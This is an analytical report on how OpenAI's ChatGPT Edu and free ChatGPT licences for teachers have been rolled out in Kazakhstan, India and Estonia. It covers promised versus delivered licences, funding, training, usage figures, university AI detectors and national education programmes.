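The Ministry of Education's target of 200,000 teachers is hard to explain. The ministry expected another 100,000 licences in the second half of the year, on top of its first 100,000. With the licences for universities and Astana Hub, that would make 265,000, which is 100,000 more than Freedom Holding is known to be paying for. The ministry may have been counting on a new group of licences under the memorandum's yearly promise, or hoping that the sponsor would pay for more. The June statements still gave the total as 165,000, and there is no sign that the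 second batch has arrived since.

The launch came in the spring. DKNews.kz's *Kazakhstan rolls out AI in schools* described it as a nationwide rollout and "not a pilot project", although the Ministry of Education had called it a pilot in March. The distinction matters because people usually run a pilot to decide whether to continue, and nobody has said what results would count as success. DKNews.kz also described the licences as "annual", so the first ones may need renewing in spring 2027.

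In the week of the OpenAI delegation's visit, from 2 to 5 June, the science ministry described all 165,000 licences as "provided", Forbes.kz reported. The digital ministry was more cautious, writing in gov.kz's *Kazakhstan entered the TOP 30 countries* that the same number of educators "are being granted access". Both statements could be true if institutions already had their licences and were still passing them on to staff. The Kazakh school year ends in late May, so many teachers probably had their first real chance to use ChatGPT Edu in class preparation that autumn.

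As of August, about 5,000 educators in the Atyrau region in western Kazakhstan had "received" licences, according to Ак Жайык's *От ChatGPT до новых школ* (2026). That matches an equal division of the first 100,000 licences among Kazakhstan's 20 regions, counting its three largest cities. Atyrau has fewer people than the average region, so it seems to have got at least its fair share. However, "received" could mean anything from an unopened invitation to an account in daily use.

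Tokayev returned to the subject on 19 November, at a forum on higher education and science. The headline of Гринько's report for Astana TV, *Токаев рассказал о партнерстве Казахстана с OpenAI и доступе всех университетов страны к ChatGPT Edu* (2026), refers to access for all the country's universities, but the article states only that teachers at Kazakh universities have gained access through the partnership with OpenAI. This could describe all 62,800 university licences or far fewer.

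### How a teacher gets access

Activation should be easy, since teachers do it at ai.bilimclass.kz, a page of the BilimClass class register.

Getting a licence is the harder step, because the 100,000 licences for schools, colleges and kindergartens cover at most about a third of their teachers. Neither the Ministry of Education nor Bilim Group seems to have published a rule for who gets one. A region might give priority to teachers of certain subjects, to volunteers, or to whoever signs up first.

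It is also unclear how the workspaces are organised. Korzhumbayev reports in *ChatGPT Edu to be introduced in Kazakhstan's schools and universities* that the January announcement promised institutions "secure, dedicated workspaces". If each school has its own, thousands of schools need someone to manage accounts and decide which models staff can use. If each region has one, a physics teacher could share her lesson tools with colleagues in other towns, but a regional official would decide which models she can use.

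The training with OpenAI specialists was due to start in January 2026 and was to cover teaching, administration and research. Nurbek said the government would train "100 per cent of faculty". The number of people who have attended is unknown. The sessions during OpenAI's June visit were mostly for other audiences. On 2 June the delegation held sessions in Astana on AI in organisations, the world economy and education. The next day it ran workshops in Almaty for the heads of universities and research institutes.

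Separately from the OpenAI deal, the Ministry of Education offers teachers a free online AI course. Orleu, the ministry's centre for teachers' professional development, adapted it with UNESCO, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Expands Free AI Training for Teachers Nationwide*. The course covers writing prompts, planning lessons, designing tests and using AI ethically. About 100,000 people enrolled in the first week and nearly half of them earned certificates, according to Tengrinews' *Teachers in Kazakhstan have started being trained in AI*. Finishing in under a week suggests the course is short, but the ministry did publish enrolment and completion figures almost immediately.

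### Is anyone using it?

Somebody almost certainly has the equivalent figures for ChatGPT Edu, because teachers activate their licences through Bilim Group's website and OpenAI's standard reports count activated accounts and weekly users. The parties could publish national totals without revealing anything about individual teachers. They may be waiting for the research that OpenAI promised, or the figures may be disappointing, but the fact that they haven't published them is only weak evidence for either explanation.

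The usage data OpenAI presented in June covers the consumer version of ChatGPT. Kazakhstan was among the top 30 countries for use per person, while Kyrgyzstan ranked 52nd and Uzbekistan 58th. Practical guidance accounted for 32.8% of use, and writing and editing for 25%. In March 2026, 23% of messages were related to work.

We can't learn much about teachers from these numbers, because people aged 18 to 34 sent 72% of the messages, and many of them must be students. Nazarbayev University's *Kazakhstan Ranks Among the World's Top 30 Countries in Per-Capita ChatGPT Usage* attributes around 70% of use to people aged 18 to 24, but this is probably a mix-up, since the digital ministry gives 36.2% for that group. The data show that ChatGPT was already popular in Kazakhstan without the licences, so some teachers who activate an Edu account will just be moving from a free one.

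Specialists in Oral, a city in western Kazakhstan, use ChatGPT Edu to prepare material for a school psychologists' periodical that they launched in print and online in October 2026, according to Карин (2026), in *Оралда тұңғыш AI-Психология басылымы жарыққа шықты*. The periodical covers changes in the law and current methods, on subjects such as bullying and children with special needs. This is a sensible use for a tool that summarises documents, provided someone checks the legal summaries before psychologists rely on them.

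ChatGPT Edu also has plenty of competition. Almaty's education department told Тихонова (2026), in *Не подсказка, а инструмент*, that more than 200,000 people in the city's education system use AI platforms "including Gemini, NotebookLM and Canva". The first two are Google products, and Canva is a design tool. The total probably includes many pupils, and ChatGPT may be among the platforms the department didn't list. Still, it's striking that the education department of the country's largest city did not mention the product that the government had been promoting for months.

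### The survey of 7,223 teachers

In June 2026 the state newspaper Казахстанская правда published results from a survey of 7,223 teachers in 20 regions. The article, *Учителя готовы к переменам* (Каринова, 2026), is by a secretary of Amanat, a pro-government political party. It is unclear who ran the survey, how they chose the teachers, and whether the answers were anonymous.

These details matter more than the large sample. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of only about 1.2 percentage points, but the results could be off by far more if schools passed on an online form and the keenest teachers filled it in. Teachers may also have felt some pressure to sound positive about a policy the president supports.

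The main results were:

- 47.9% used AI tools when planning lessons.
- 45.7% used AI as a source of ideas and professional support, alongside their colleagues.
- More than 93% were willing to use new teaching methods and tools.
- More than 41% named working with AI as the training they most wanted, the highest figure for any subject.
- 61.5% worried that pupils would become less independent, 58% that their critical thinking would weaken, and 54.2% about academic honesty.
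- Almost half found it hard to tell whether a pupil had used AI for an assignment.

The survey covered AI tools in general, so it doesn't show how many teachers use ChatGPT Edu. If the 47.9% figure holds for the whole country, about 115,000 to 182,000 of the estimated 240,000 to 380,000 schoolteachers were already using AI to plan lessons. That is more than the 100,000 licences for all schools, colleges and kindergartens combined. Many teachers must therefore be using free or rival tools, and will probably continue to.

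The demand for training suggests that access is not the main obstacle for many teachers. A teacher who already has a free chatbot may gain more from a good course on checking its answers than from a better chatbot.

Каринова also reports that teachers who use AI actively are much more likely to set tasks at different levels of difficulty. She presents this as a benefit of AI, but adapting lessons could easily be what leads teachers to use AI, because those who already do it have more reason to try a tool that helps. At every level of experience, between 71% and 77% of teachers regularly adapted tasks to their pupils, which leaves limited room for AI to raise that share.

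### The May decree and the missed deadlines

While the licences were going out, the president started a separate programme. On 12 May 2026 Tokayev signed a decree on AI in secondary education with a tight schedule, which Omirgazy (2026), in *Kazakhstan Adopts Decree to Introduce AI into Secondary Education System*, and The Times of Central Asia's *Tokayev Criticizes Delays in Kazakhstan's School AI Rollout* (2026) describe:

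- By 1 June, the government was to propose a pilot project.
- By 1 July, it was to approve an action plan for 2026 to 2029, covering personalised learning, digital infrastructure, teacher training and the protection of pupils' data.
- By 1 August, pilot schools were to have their equipment and fast internet, and the regions were to have their own matching plans.
- By 1 September, the government was to adopt national standards for the use of AI in schools and a plan for teachers' professional development.

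In late August, at the annual conference for educators, Tokayev said that the government had failed to prepare properly for the new school year, which he called "a major shortcoming". He didn't say which deadlines it had missed, but those for the regional plans may be among them. On 29 July, three days before Almaty's plan was due, officials there were promising only to approve it before the school year began.

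Tokayev's criticism was about the decree, not ChatGPT Edu. The OpenAI deal predates the decree by six months and is privately funded. *ИИ-ассистент для учителей и цифровые уроки* (Ли, 2026) reports that at an exhibition during the same conference, the president saw an AI assistant for teachers called WONK and a third-grade mathematics lesson that used Qalam AI and other digital products. His press service did not mention ChatGPT Edu in its account of the visit.

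The rural-school pilot is also separate. It began on 1 September in ten small schools in the Pavlodar and Kyzylorda regions. Officials planned to expand it to 50 schools in November and add another 300 in January 2027. Even then it would reach only about 4% of the country's schools. The pilot tests personalised learning in fourth-grade mathematics, digital literacy, native-language classes and AI. Astana TV's *Қазақстанда ауыл мектептеріне арналған ұлттық ЖИ-білім беру платформасының пилоттық жобасы іске қосылды* (2026) calls the software a "national AI education platform". Pupils use AI to learn in this pilot, whereas most ChatGPT Edu licences are for staff.

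Delays to the decree could still affect teachers with ChatGPT Edu, because the national standards are supposed to cover AI-generated teaching material, assessment and academic integrity. Without them, a teacher has to rely on her school's rules, if it has any, to know whether she may upload pupils' essays for draft feedback. The decree also sets no minimum age for pupils, although UNESCO recommends a minimum of 13 for using generative AI independently.

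It is unclear whether the government met the September deadline. On 5 October, Tokayev was still telling the government to pay "particular attention" to AI lessons in schools and to introduce the technology systematically (Birbayeva, 2026, *Tokayev Says Teachers Matter More Than Ever in AI Era*).

### How good is ChatGPT's Kazakh?

ChatGPT Edu is supposed to work with teaching materials in Kazakh, Russian and English. It is probably weakest in Kazakh, because there is much less Kazakh text for models to learn from. But neither OpenAI nor its partners in Kazakhstan seem to have published test results showing how large the gap is.

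OpenAI and Qazaq Tili, an international association for the Kazakh language, have now built a set of tests to measure the quality of ChatGPT's Kazakh. The tests cover grammar, natural phrasing, proverbs, translation, children's literature and safety, according to Omirgazy (2026), in *ChatGPT's Kazakh Language Push Shows Why AI Must Go Beyond English*. Another test has 500 questions on Kazakh history, traditions and culture. The developers wrote the tests in Kazakh. Translated English tests would have missed many of the mistakes that matter to Kazakh speakers, such as a proverb that is grammatically correct but nobody would say.

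The partners are also collecting Kazakh text to improve ChatGPT's translation and speech recognition and to reduce culturally inaccurate answers. By September 2026 they had 14 billion tokens (words or parts of words), including more than 10 billion from archives, museums, libraries and other sources. This is a lot for Kazakh, but large language models train on trillions of tokens.

Rauan Kenzhekhanuly, the president of Qazaq Tili, also founded Bilim Group. His involvement may help the improvements reach teachers sooner, but it also means the tests come from people with an interest in the product's success. Independent researchers could resolve that concern by running the tests on ChatGPT and its rivals, including the Kazakh models KazLLM and AlemLLM.

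During the June visit, OpenAI reported that Kazakh was one of the fastest-growing languages on ChatGPT. This measures demand, and a language that starts from a small base can grow quickly even if the answers are mediocre. For now, a teacher who uses ChatGPT to write worksheets in Kazakh should check them more carefully than she would in Russian or English, especially reading exercises for seven-year-olds, where a clumsy sentence does more harm than in a memo to colleagues.

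### Universities promote AI and buy detectors

Universities have had longer than schools to develop rules on AI, but these are inconsistent. The science ministry opposes a complete ban and allows students to use AI if they do so honestly and openly. A 2024 "Inter-University Standard for the Use of AI" formalised this position. Nurbek said in February 2026 that almost 95% of students had completed AI training.

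Meanwhile, universities are paying for software that tries to detect AI-written text. The company Antiplagiat.Kazakhstan introduced a detector in spring 2025, and state and national universities have since bought it on a large scale, according to The Times of Central Asia's *AI in Kazakh Universities* (2026). Kazakh National Medical University signed a contract worth about $27,000, and Toraighyrov University spent around $19,000 over several purchases. Most of the contracts went to a single supplier without competition.

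A university can reasonably help its lecturers draft course materials with ChatGPT Edu while checking that students write their own theses. But AI detectors only estimate how likely it is that a machine wrote a text. Suppose a university checks 1,000 theses, 300 of which contain undeclared AI text, and the detector catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 275 theses, and 35 of them, about one in eight, would belong to innocent students. The Ministry of Education has said that such tools can't serve as indisputable proof of misconduct.

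Some university rules also predate AI-written student work. Documents from Yessenov University and Narxoz University do not mention AI. Al-Farabi Kazakh National University regulates it, but still requires diploma theses to score at least 75% for originality. If that score measures overlap with existing texts, as such scores usually do, it is unlikely to detect ChatGPT's writing, because ChatGPT writes new sentences every time. The check could also fail a student who quotes many sources.

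The ministry says it would prefer to improve assessment. Lecturers could, for example, ask students to defend their work orally or hand in drafts along the way. But Nurbek expects "huge resistance" from professors whose courses have become outdated. ChatGPT Edu can help willing lecturers redesign exams, though they would still need extra time to hear oral defences and read drafts.

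## What did OpenAI promise India's teachers, and what has arrived?

OpenAI promised Indian educators and students about 500,000 free ChatGPT licences by late February 2026, but it does not appear to have published how many it delivered. Most of its later announcements are about universities, which are due to get more than 100,000 ChatGPT Edu licences and will probably pay for them. In schools, the best-documented result is a course that more than 350 teachers completed at one school in Bangalore. From November 2025 OpenAI also offered anyone in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, normally a paid plan, so teachers could use it without waiting for a licence.

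### The Learning Accelerator

OpenAI announced the Learning Accelerator on 25 August 2025 at an education summit in New Delhi. More students use ChatGPT in India than in any other country, and the company called India a "lighthouse" for its global education strategy, according to Herald Goa's *OpenAI Offers 500,000 Free ChatGPT Licences in India*. The same day, OpenAI named Raghav Gupta, who had run the online course company Coursera in the region, as its head of education for India and Asia Pacific.

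OpenAI planned to distribute the licences through the Ministry of Education, the technical college regulator AICTE, and the private school association ARISE.

| Partner | Intended recipients | Who chooses them | Version | Licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Education | Teachers of Classes 1 to 12 in government schools | OpenAI, with the ministry's help | Unknown | Unknown |
| AICTE | Students and teaching staff at technical colleges | AICTE picks the institutions | ChatGPT Go | 150,000 |
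| ARISE | Teachers at private member schools | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The ministry was to help OpenAI find government schools where ChatGPT could improve lesson planning and pupils' results, according to Rediff's *500K Free ChatGPT Licences for India* (2025). Harikumar Janakiraman, the ministry's director of digital education, welcomed the partnership as a way to bring AI to government school teachers across the country, according to Magzter's *OpenAI Announces India Tie Ups to Improve Learning Outcomes*. Neither side seems to have published a list of schools or a way for teachers to apply. Leah Belsky, OpenAI's vice-president of education, stressed that ChatGPT works on basic smartphones and in 11 Indian languages, which would help in poorer schools if their teachers heard about the offer.

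The AICTE terms are much clearer. In early September 2025, AICTE and OpenAI signed a memorandum for 150,000 six-month ChatGPT Go licences, starting with a pilot of 5,000, according to Rising Kashmir's *AICTE signs MoU with OpenAI to advance AI in education*. AICTE agreed to identify the institutions, help people get access and run campaigns to encourage use. The licences were meant mainly for colleges in India's mid-sized and smaller cities. Shukla (2025), in *AICTE partners with OpenAI to provide 1.5 lakh free ChatGPT Go licenses*, adds that the offer was for public institutions.

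AICTE and OpenAI also agreed to track usage together. ChatGPT Go has no administrator reports, so AICTE probably depends on OpenAI for the numbers.

ARISE's part is the least clear. OpenAI gave a masterclass on lesson planning and personalised learning at ARISE's annual conference in September 2025. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI and ARISE collaborate to empower K-12 educators in India*, the association described the wider collaboration as training, awareness programmes and "usage enablement" for its member schools. "Usage enablement" could mean paid licences or just help with the free version.

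If AICTE's 150,000 licences are part of the half million, about 350,000 remain for government and ARISE schools combined. That would cover at most 3.5% of India's 10.1 million school teachers.

OpenAI gave itself six months, until about 25 February 2026, to distribute the licences. According to Rediff, each licence was also free for six months, so even a teacher who got one on the last day would have lost it in late August 2026 unless OpenAI extended the term.

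### OpenAI pays

OpenAI pays for these licences itself, with no outside sponsor like Freedom Holding. At the launch, Belsky said the company was not looking to make money from them "as of now" and that its focus was "access and training", Rediff reported. Herald Goa wrote in its headline that OpenAI "rules out" a paid education push, but Belsky's wording left the company free to charge later. By February 2026, OpenAI was signing up Indian universities for ChatGPT Edu, a product it normally sells.

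Belsky also said that in return, OpenAI hoped to learn how 500,000 people, mainly educators, used ChatGPT, and then repeat what worked.

At ChatGPT Go's price of ₹399 a month, a six-month licence would cost ₹2,394. The 150,000 AICTE licences would be worth about ₹359 million, or $4.1 million, and half a million licences would be worth about $13.6 million. The gift probably cost OpenAI much less, because it pays for the computing that people actually use and many recipients would never have bought a subscription.

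Nobody in India bought the licences, so no customer there has an invoice to compare with what OpenAI delivered. AICTE has its memorandum, but government school teachers seem to have only the announcement. In Kazakhstan, by contrast, Freedom Holding has a commercial reason to check what OpenAI delivered.

### The IIT Madras study

At the same summit, OpenAI signed a research agreement with the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, one of the country's leading technical institutes, and promised it $500,000 in research funding, or about $1 for every promised licence.

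The institute is to run long-term studies of how AI can improve learning outcomes and which new teaching methods it makes possible. The work is supposed to draw on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain learns and remembers. The research responds to a worry OpenAI described in its announcement, that students can now get answers instantly, so ChatGPT might help them skip the thinking that makes them learn.

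Neither OpenAI nor IIT Madras appears to have published any results by December 2026. Fifteen months is not long for this kind of research, so the lack of findings is not suspicious. At this stage, it would be more useful to know how many students are taking part, in which subjects, and what the researchers are comparing.

OpenAI is paying for research on its own product and wants to use the findings to improve it. Gupta promised that OpenAI would make the results public "when the study results are published", but that doesn't commit anyone to publishing unflattering results. The researchers could address much of this problem by registering their hypotheses and methods before they collect data.

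The free year of ChatGPT Go probably made the research harder too. The obvious way to measure the effect of a licence is to give one to some teachers and compare their classes with similar classes whose teachers don't have one. OpenAI's pilot of 5,000 licences could have been a good start, but from November 2025, teachers in the comparison group could sign up for Go themselves. Researchers could still test the effect of training, or compare ordinary ChatGPT with study mode, which asks students questions and guides them through a problem step by step.

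### A free year for everyone

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go in India in August 2025, and within a month the number of paying ChatGPT subscribers there had more than doubled, according to The Hitavada's *OpenAI’s big bet on India* (2025). OpenAI then offered the plan free for 12 months to any user in India who signed up during a promotional period starting on 4 November, Outlook Business' *OpenAI Offers Free One-Year ChatGPT Go Access in India Starting November 4* reported. Go offered higher usage limits than the free version at the time, a longer memory, and larger uploads, which would help a teacher who wants to work from a whole textbook chapter.

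To get the free year, users had to add a payment method, though OpenAI would charge nothing during that year, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go now free for one year in India* (2025). My Mobile India's *OpenAI Offers Free 12-Month ChatGPT Go Subscription to Indian Users* reports that the subscription would renew at the standard price after 12 months unless the user cancelled it. On those terms, the first free years ended in November 2026. A teacher who forgot to cancel would then pay ₹4,788 a year at the launch price.

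Competition for users probably explains the free year better than OpenAI's stated reasons, which were its "India-first" commitment and support for the government's IndiaAI Mission. OpenAI announced the offer in late October 2025. Before the month ended, Google and the Indian conglomerate Reliance offered customers of the mobile network Jio 18 free months of Google AI Pro, worth ₹35,100, according to Bordoloi (2025), in *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft*. That is more than seven times the list price of a year of Go. Bordoloi describes India as a key market in a "gold rush" for the next billion AI users.

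The free year made the AICTE licences look less generous. When AICTE signed its memorandum, its chairman, T. G. Sitharam, urged OpenAI to extend the free period beyond six months, according to Greater Kashmir's *AICTE, OpenAI ink MoU to democratise AI education in India* (2025). Two months later, anyone in the country could get free access for twice as long. A lecturer with an AICTE licence might still benefit from the training and might not have to enter payment details, but the public offer was otherwise better.

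### Did the 500,000 licences arrive?

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of what it promised has arrived. The company does not seem to have published the total number of licences allotted, licences activated or regular users for any of the three partners. There is also no public sign of whether AICTE's pilot of 5,000 licences led to the national rollout.

On 18 February 2026, a week before its deadline, OpenAI launched a national programme at the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi. The launch was a good opportunity to report any success with the half million licences or the Learning Accelerator, but OpenAI's announcement included neither. It covered data centres, company contracts, professional certificates and university licences (OpenAI, 2026). Two weeks later the Press Information Bureau published a government overview of AI in Indian education that covers projects with Microsoft, Meta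 and the AI search company Perplexity, but none with OpenAI.

This silence is weak evidence on its own, because a summit announcement doesn't have to include every earlier project. But companies rarely keep quiet about a target they have met, and OpenAI published other large numbers that day, including 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in India. OpenAI probably missed the target in its original form.

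The free year may be the main reason. Once teachers could claim it on their phones, OpenAI had little reason to spend months selecting schools and sending out individual licences. The 100 million weekly users almost certainly include hundreds of thousands of educators, and many of them must have taken the offer. OpenAI could argue that it kept its promise by giving them the free year.

A public offer would be a poor substitute, though. The original plan combined access with training, and the ministry was to help direct it towards government schools. A public offer is more likely to reach teachers who already follow technology news and are comfortable giving an app their payment details. There seems to be no published evidence that any government school received licences through the Learning Accelerator.

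### Training teachers

The clearest example from a school is Delhi Public School Bangalore North, which is private. More than 350 of its teachers completed ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers, an OpenAI course on using the tool for lessons and administrative work. The training began in 2025 and came with free access to ChatGPT Go, according to OpenAI's *How a Bangalore school is training teachers for the AI era* (2026).

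The school's own analysis found that "many" of these teachers were actively using ChatGPT for teaching and planning, and that many reported no difficulties. Without percentages, "many" could mean a quarter of the teachers or nearly all of them. The account also comes from OpenAI's website, which would be unlikely to feature a school with disappointing results. The school's leaders asked when OpenAI would open the course to students in grades 9 to 12, which suggests that they, at least, were pleased with it.

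It is not clear whether the teachers' Go accounts came from the Learning Accelerator or the public offer. In September 2026, Gupta still used the same school and figure as his example in an interview with Dhruvaraj (2026), *India is OpenAI’s biggest student market globally*. Even if all 350 accounts counted, they would be 0.07% of the half million.

AICTE's memorandum also included sessions in which OpenAI would prepare college staff to teach their colleagues. This approach suits a country the size of India, because if OpenAI trained 1,000 lecturers and each trained 30 others, the training would reach 30,000 people. But the quality can drop at each step, and neither AICTE nor OpenAI seems to have reported how many people took part.

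Indian teachers have alternatives to OpenAI. The government's SOAR programme has a 45-hour module called "AI for Educators", which covers teaching methods, classroom tools and ethics. Google is bringing its free Gemini training for teachers to India, according to its *New partnerships to support India’s educators and learners*.

### The university licences

OpenAI has been much more specific about universities. In February 2026 it announced a first group of six institutions:

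- the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi
- the Indian Institute of Management (IIM) Ahmedabad, a leading business school
- the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi
- Manipal Academy of Higher Education
- the University of Petroleum and Energy Studies (UPES)
- Pearl Academy, a design school

OpenAI promised India's teachers ChatGPT Edu, help setting it up, guidance for each discipline and rules for responsible use, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI's Big India Push*.

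At least two of these institutions decided to cover the whole campus. IIM Ahmedabad is giving access to all students, faculty and staff because it wants its graduates to be able to work with AI as managers. According to Mitchell (2026), in *UPES adopts ChatGPT Edu for campus-wide AI rollout*, UPES is doing the same and plans to build an AI tutor that follows each programme semester by semester and a service that guides students through university procedures. Most of these licences must therefore go to students, so they are a poor guide to how many educators have ChatGPT.

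The figure of 100,000 looks more like a commitment that OpenAI repeats than a count of activated licences. In February, Deccan Chronicle reported that the initiative "will support" more than 100,000 people, as a goal for the coming year. On 18 February, OpenAI wrote that its partnerships were "providing" more than 100,000 ChatGPT Edu licences. In September, Gupta gave Dhruvaraj the same figure, although his list of institutions now included IIM Indore and DIT University. A count of activated licences would probably have changed over those seven months, as universities joined and rolled out the product.

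It is unclear whether these licences are part of the half million OpenAI promised or additional to it. OpenAI did not link them to the Learning Accelerator, and only some of the recipients belong to the groups it named in August 2025. Even if all of them counted, they would cover a fifth of the promise.

IIT Delhi is missing from OpenAI's list of 18 February and the one in September. Both lists give only examples, so the omission may mean nothing.

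In November 2026 OpenAI added an offer for individual researchers in India. They can apply from 20 November for 12 free months of ChatGPT Plus, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI offers 12 months of free ChatGPT Plus to researchers in India* (2026). The offer is for scientific work, so lecturers who mainly teach may not qualify, and school teachers probably won't.

### Who pays for the university licences?

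The universities probably pay for their licences, but neither they nor OpenAI seem to have published the contracts or the price. OpenAI told journalists that the August 2025 licences were free, but it did not use that word for the university licences on 18 February.

Contracts for this product are normally confidential, according to a post on Oxford Law Blogs about such deals in general. Its author knows of no university that has published its licence agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft or Google, but still infers that universities pay, because OpenAI markets ChatGPT Edu alongside its business products.

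The University of California, Davis pays $144 per person a year for ChatGPT Edu, down from $240, according to UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms*. At that price, 100,000 licences would cost $14.4 million a year, but Indian universities almost certainly pay less. A year of ChatGPT Go costs about $54 in India at the launch price, and few universities there would pay nearly three times as much for every student.

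OpenAI may also have given the first group a free or heavily discounted period, since well-known institutions such as IIM Ahmedabad are good advertising. If so, the universities' main decision will be whether to renew.

### Why universities moved faster than schools

Gupta's explanation is that schools worry more about misuse. At an event described in Kanchwala's *'Students Using AI As A Shortcut Or Cheating Tool Is Worrisome'*, he said school leaders fear that pupils will use ChatGPT to avoid learning, a concern he accepted as legitimate. He said universities are discussing how to update courses and prepare students for work, and gave the example of lecturers who want to replace 30-year-old case studies with current ones.

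This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the Learning Accelerator's school licences were for teachers, who can plan lessons with ChatGPT without any pupils using it. Several practical differences probably mattered at least as much.

One agreement with a university can reach as many people as agreements with about 2,000 average schools. Indian schools have about seven teachers each on average, while the seven institutions that Gupta named in September would average about 14,000 licences each if they share 100,000.

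Government schools are also harder to sign up than universities. The national government and the states share responsibility for education, and most government school teachers work for the states. The ministry in New Delhi can recommend schools, but a large rollout would need the cooperation of many state education departments. A university's leadership can decide for everyone on campus, and the university usually has an IT department and a list of institutional email addresses, which make ChatGPT Edu much easier to set up.

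In 2026 Google announced partnerships with Indian state governments, and with UNICEF, to improve AI literacy among teachers and students. OpenAI has at least one state agreement, in Odisha, but the training there is for college students and government officials, according to Convergence Now's *Odisha Brings OpenAI into Colleges and State Departments for AI Training*. OpenAI is also giving Odisha's IT department credits to build its own tools on OpenAI's models, and one early idea is an assistant for civil servants.

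Finally, universities are better customers. Private ones like Manipal and UPES can pass the cost on through fees and use the software to attract applicants, which a village school can't do. OpenAI may have been sincere about government schools and still put more effort into the deals that bring in money.

Sitharam urged OpenAI to give priority to institutions in smaller cities, and the result falls far short of that. UPES is in Dehradun, which is not one of India's largest cities, but the known recipients are mostly elite public institutes and private universities.

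### AICTE's deal with Perplexity

Besides working with OpenAI, AICTE has a partnership with Perplexity, whose search engine answers questions in full sentences with links to sources. According to the Press Information Bureau, the partnership is meant to support 40 million students at 14,000 institutions. Students get access to Perplexity's website and app through their institutions, and the plan includes training for teaching staff and pilot launches in selected centres.

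Perplexity's figure of 40 million students is more than 260 times OpenAI's 150,000 licences for AICTE colleges, but the two numbers measure different things. OpenAI promised a fixed number of subscriptions to a paid plan. Forty million is close to the total number of students in Indian higher education, so it is probably the audience AICTE hopes to reach through its communication channels. The government overview doesn't specify whether Perplexity is giving students its paid version, or how many have used it.

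AICTE is also involved in a programme with Meta that aims to train 100,000 students and young developers in open-source AI over three years. Having several suppliers is useful for the colleges. A lecturer could ask ChatGPT and Perplexity the same question and show students where the answers differ, and if one company ended its free offer, the college would still have another tool.

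## How does OpenAI approach national education markets?

OpenAI usually starts by giving teachers ChatGPT for free, working through a local partner and studying how they use it. It has described this approach openly. It has not said that it expects governments to pay later, but that seems a likely commercial reason for giving so much away. Since January 2026, much of this work has come under one programme, Education for Countries. Kazakhstan joined at the start, but India is not on OpenAI's published lists of members.

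### What a government gets

OpenAI (2026) announced Education for Countries on 21 January as part of OpenAI for Countries, its wider programme for governments. It offers ministries and national groups of universities:

- access to ChatGPT Edu, including study mode and canvas (a workspace for editing texts and code), which a country can adapt to its own priorities
- large national studies of how AI affects learning and teachers' productivity
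- training for teachers and students, with certificates they can earn through ChatGPT
- contact with the other governments, researchers and education leaders in the programme

OpenAI did not list what a government must do in return. Its announcement includes no price, minimum order or contract length, and does not require members to use only OpenAI's products. Any such terms must be in separate contracts, like the main agreement in Kazakhstan. In a May update, OpenAI (2026) wrote that deployments "begin as research partnerships", so members presumably have to let researchers study how their teachers and students use ChatGPT.

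Joining probably changed little about Kazakhstan's licences, because Freedom Holding had already promised to pay for them. Joining mainly added the research and the contact with other governments.

The first group had eight members: Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, the United Arab Emirates, and Italy's Conference of University Rectors. Some news reports differed, such as one in The Astana Times that included Singapore and left out Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago and the Italian rectors. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Joins OpenAI’s Education for Countries Initiative* (2026) lists the same eight as OpenAI. Singapore joined four months after the first group, on 20 May.

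### Estonia came first

OpenAI (2025) announced its agreement with Estonia on 25 February 2025, eleven months before it launched the programme. It called this the first time a government had used ChatGPT Edu to reach students nationwide. OpenAI agreed to supply the software, technical support and access to its API, which lets programmers build tools on OpenAI's models. The deal is part of AI Leap, a public-private programme launched by Estonia's president, Alar Karis, and modelled on Tiger Leap, which brought computers into Estonian schools in the 1990s.

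Estonia did not want to rely on OpenAI alone. Euronews (2025) reported that it was also negotiating with Anthropic when it announced AI Leap. Estonia later made a deal with Google. According to The Innovator's *Estonia's AI Leap*, the ministry also wanted a European chatbot and talked to the French company Mistral AI, but Mistral's product wasn't ready.

Estonian teachers had free premium versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini from August 2025, according to Apolitical, a website where public servants share case studies. Pupils had to wait until late January 2026, because schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in lessons until the country changed its law in December 2025.

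The pupils' version is also a different product. Estonian officials and researchers worked with OpenAI to adapt it from ChatGPT Edu, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. A pupil who requests an essay about Greek gods first gets a question about what the essay is for. The developers test the product against 19 criteria from Estonian educational psychologists, such as whether it prompts pupils to catch their own mistakes.

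In May 2026 OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT Edu "now reaches over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers" in Estonia. TI-Hüpe (2026), the foundation that runs AI Leap, published more detailed figures for the same month. Of the 19,674 pupils it had invited, 12,417 had opened an account and 5,705 used it that month. Of the 5,174 teachers it had invited, 3,895 had opened an account and 2,113 used it.

About 29% of the invited pupils and 41% of the invited teachers were using ChatGPT Edu. The foundation missed its targets for opened accounts and monthly use in both groups. These figures exclude Gemini, which some teachers may have preferred. But OpenAI clearly used "reaches" to mean something close to "invites", so its numbers for other countries need the same caution.

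Education for Countries repeats the main features of the Estonian deal: it starts with teachers before pupils, adapts the software to the country, and includes research during the rollout. Estonia's TI-Hüpe plans to have a version of its approach ready for other countries in the 2027/28 school year.

Kazakhstan has followed the same order as Estonia and also uses private money. However, Estonia has a second supplier, regularly publishes how many people use the accounts, and has started a randomised trial, which assigns pupils or schools to treatments by chance. The University of Tartu leads the trial with Stanford University and OpenAI. OpenAI's involvement makes the trial less independent, but Kazakhstan has no comparable public study.

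### How far has the programme spread?

OpenAI's May update included the national usage figures that are missing from the Kazakh announcements. According to OpenAI, 44,000 active educators, equal to about 27% of the 165,000 licences, sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month, an average of 34 each. More than 84,000 educators had completed training in AI.

This is a respectable start for a rollout only a few weeks old, and much better evidence than the ministries' totals of "provided" licences. But OpenAI didn't define "active", and many teachers try a new tool once and then forget about it, so a figure for October or November would be more informative. Nine in ten surveyed educators called ChatGPT Edu useful for work, though OpenAI didn't report how many took part or who they were.

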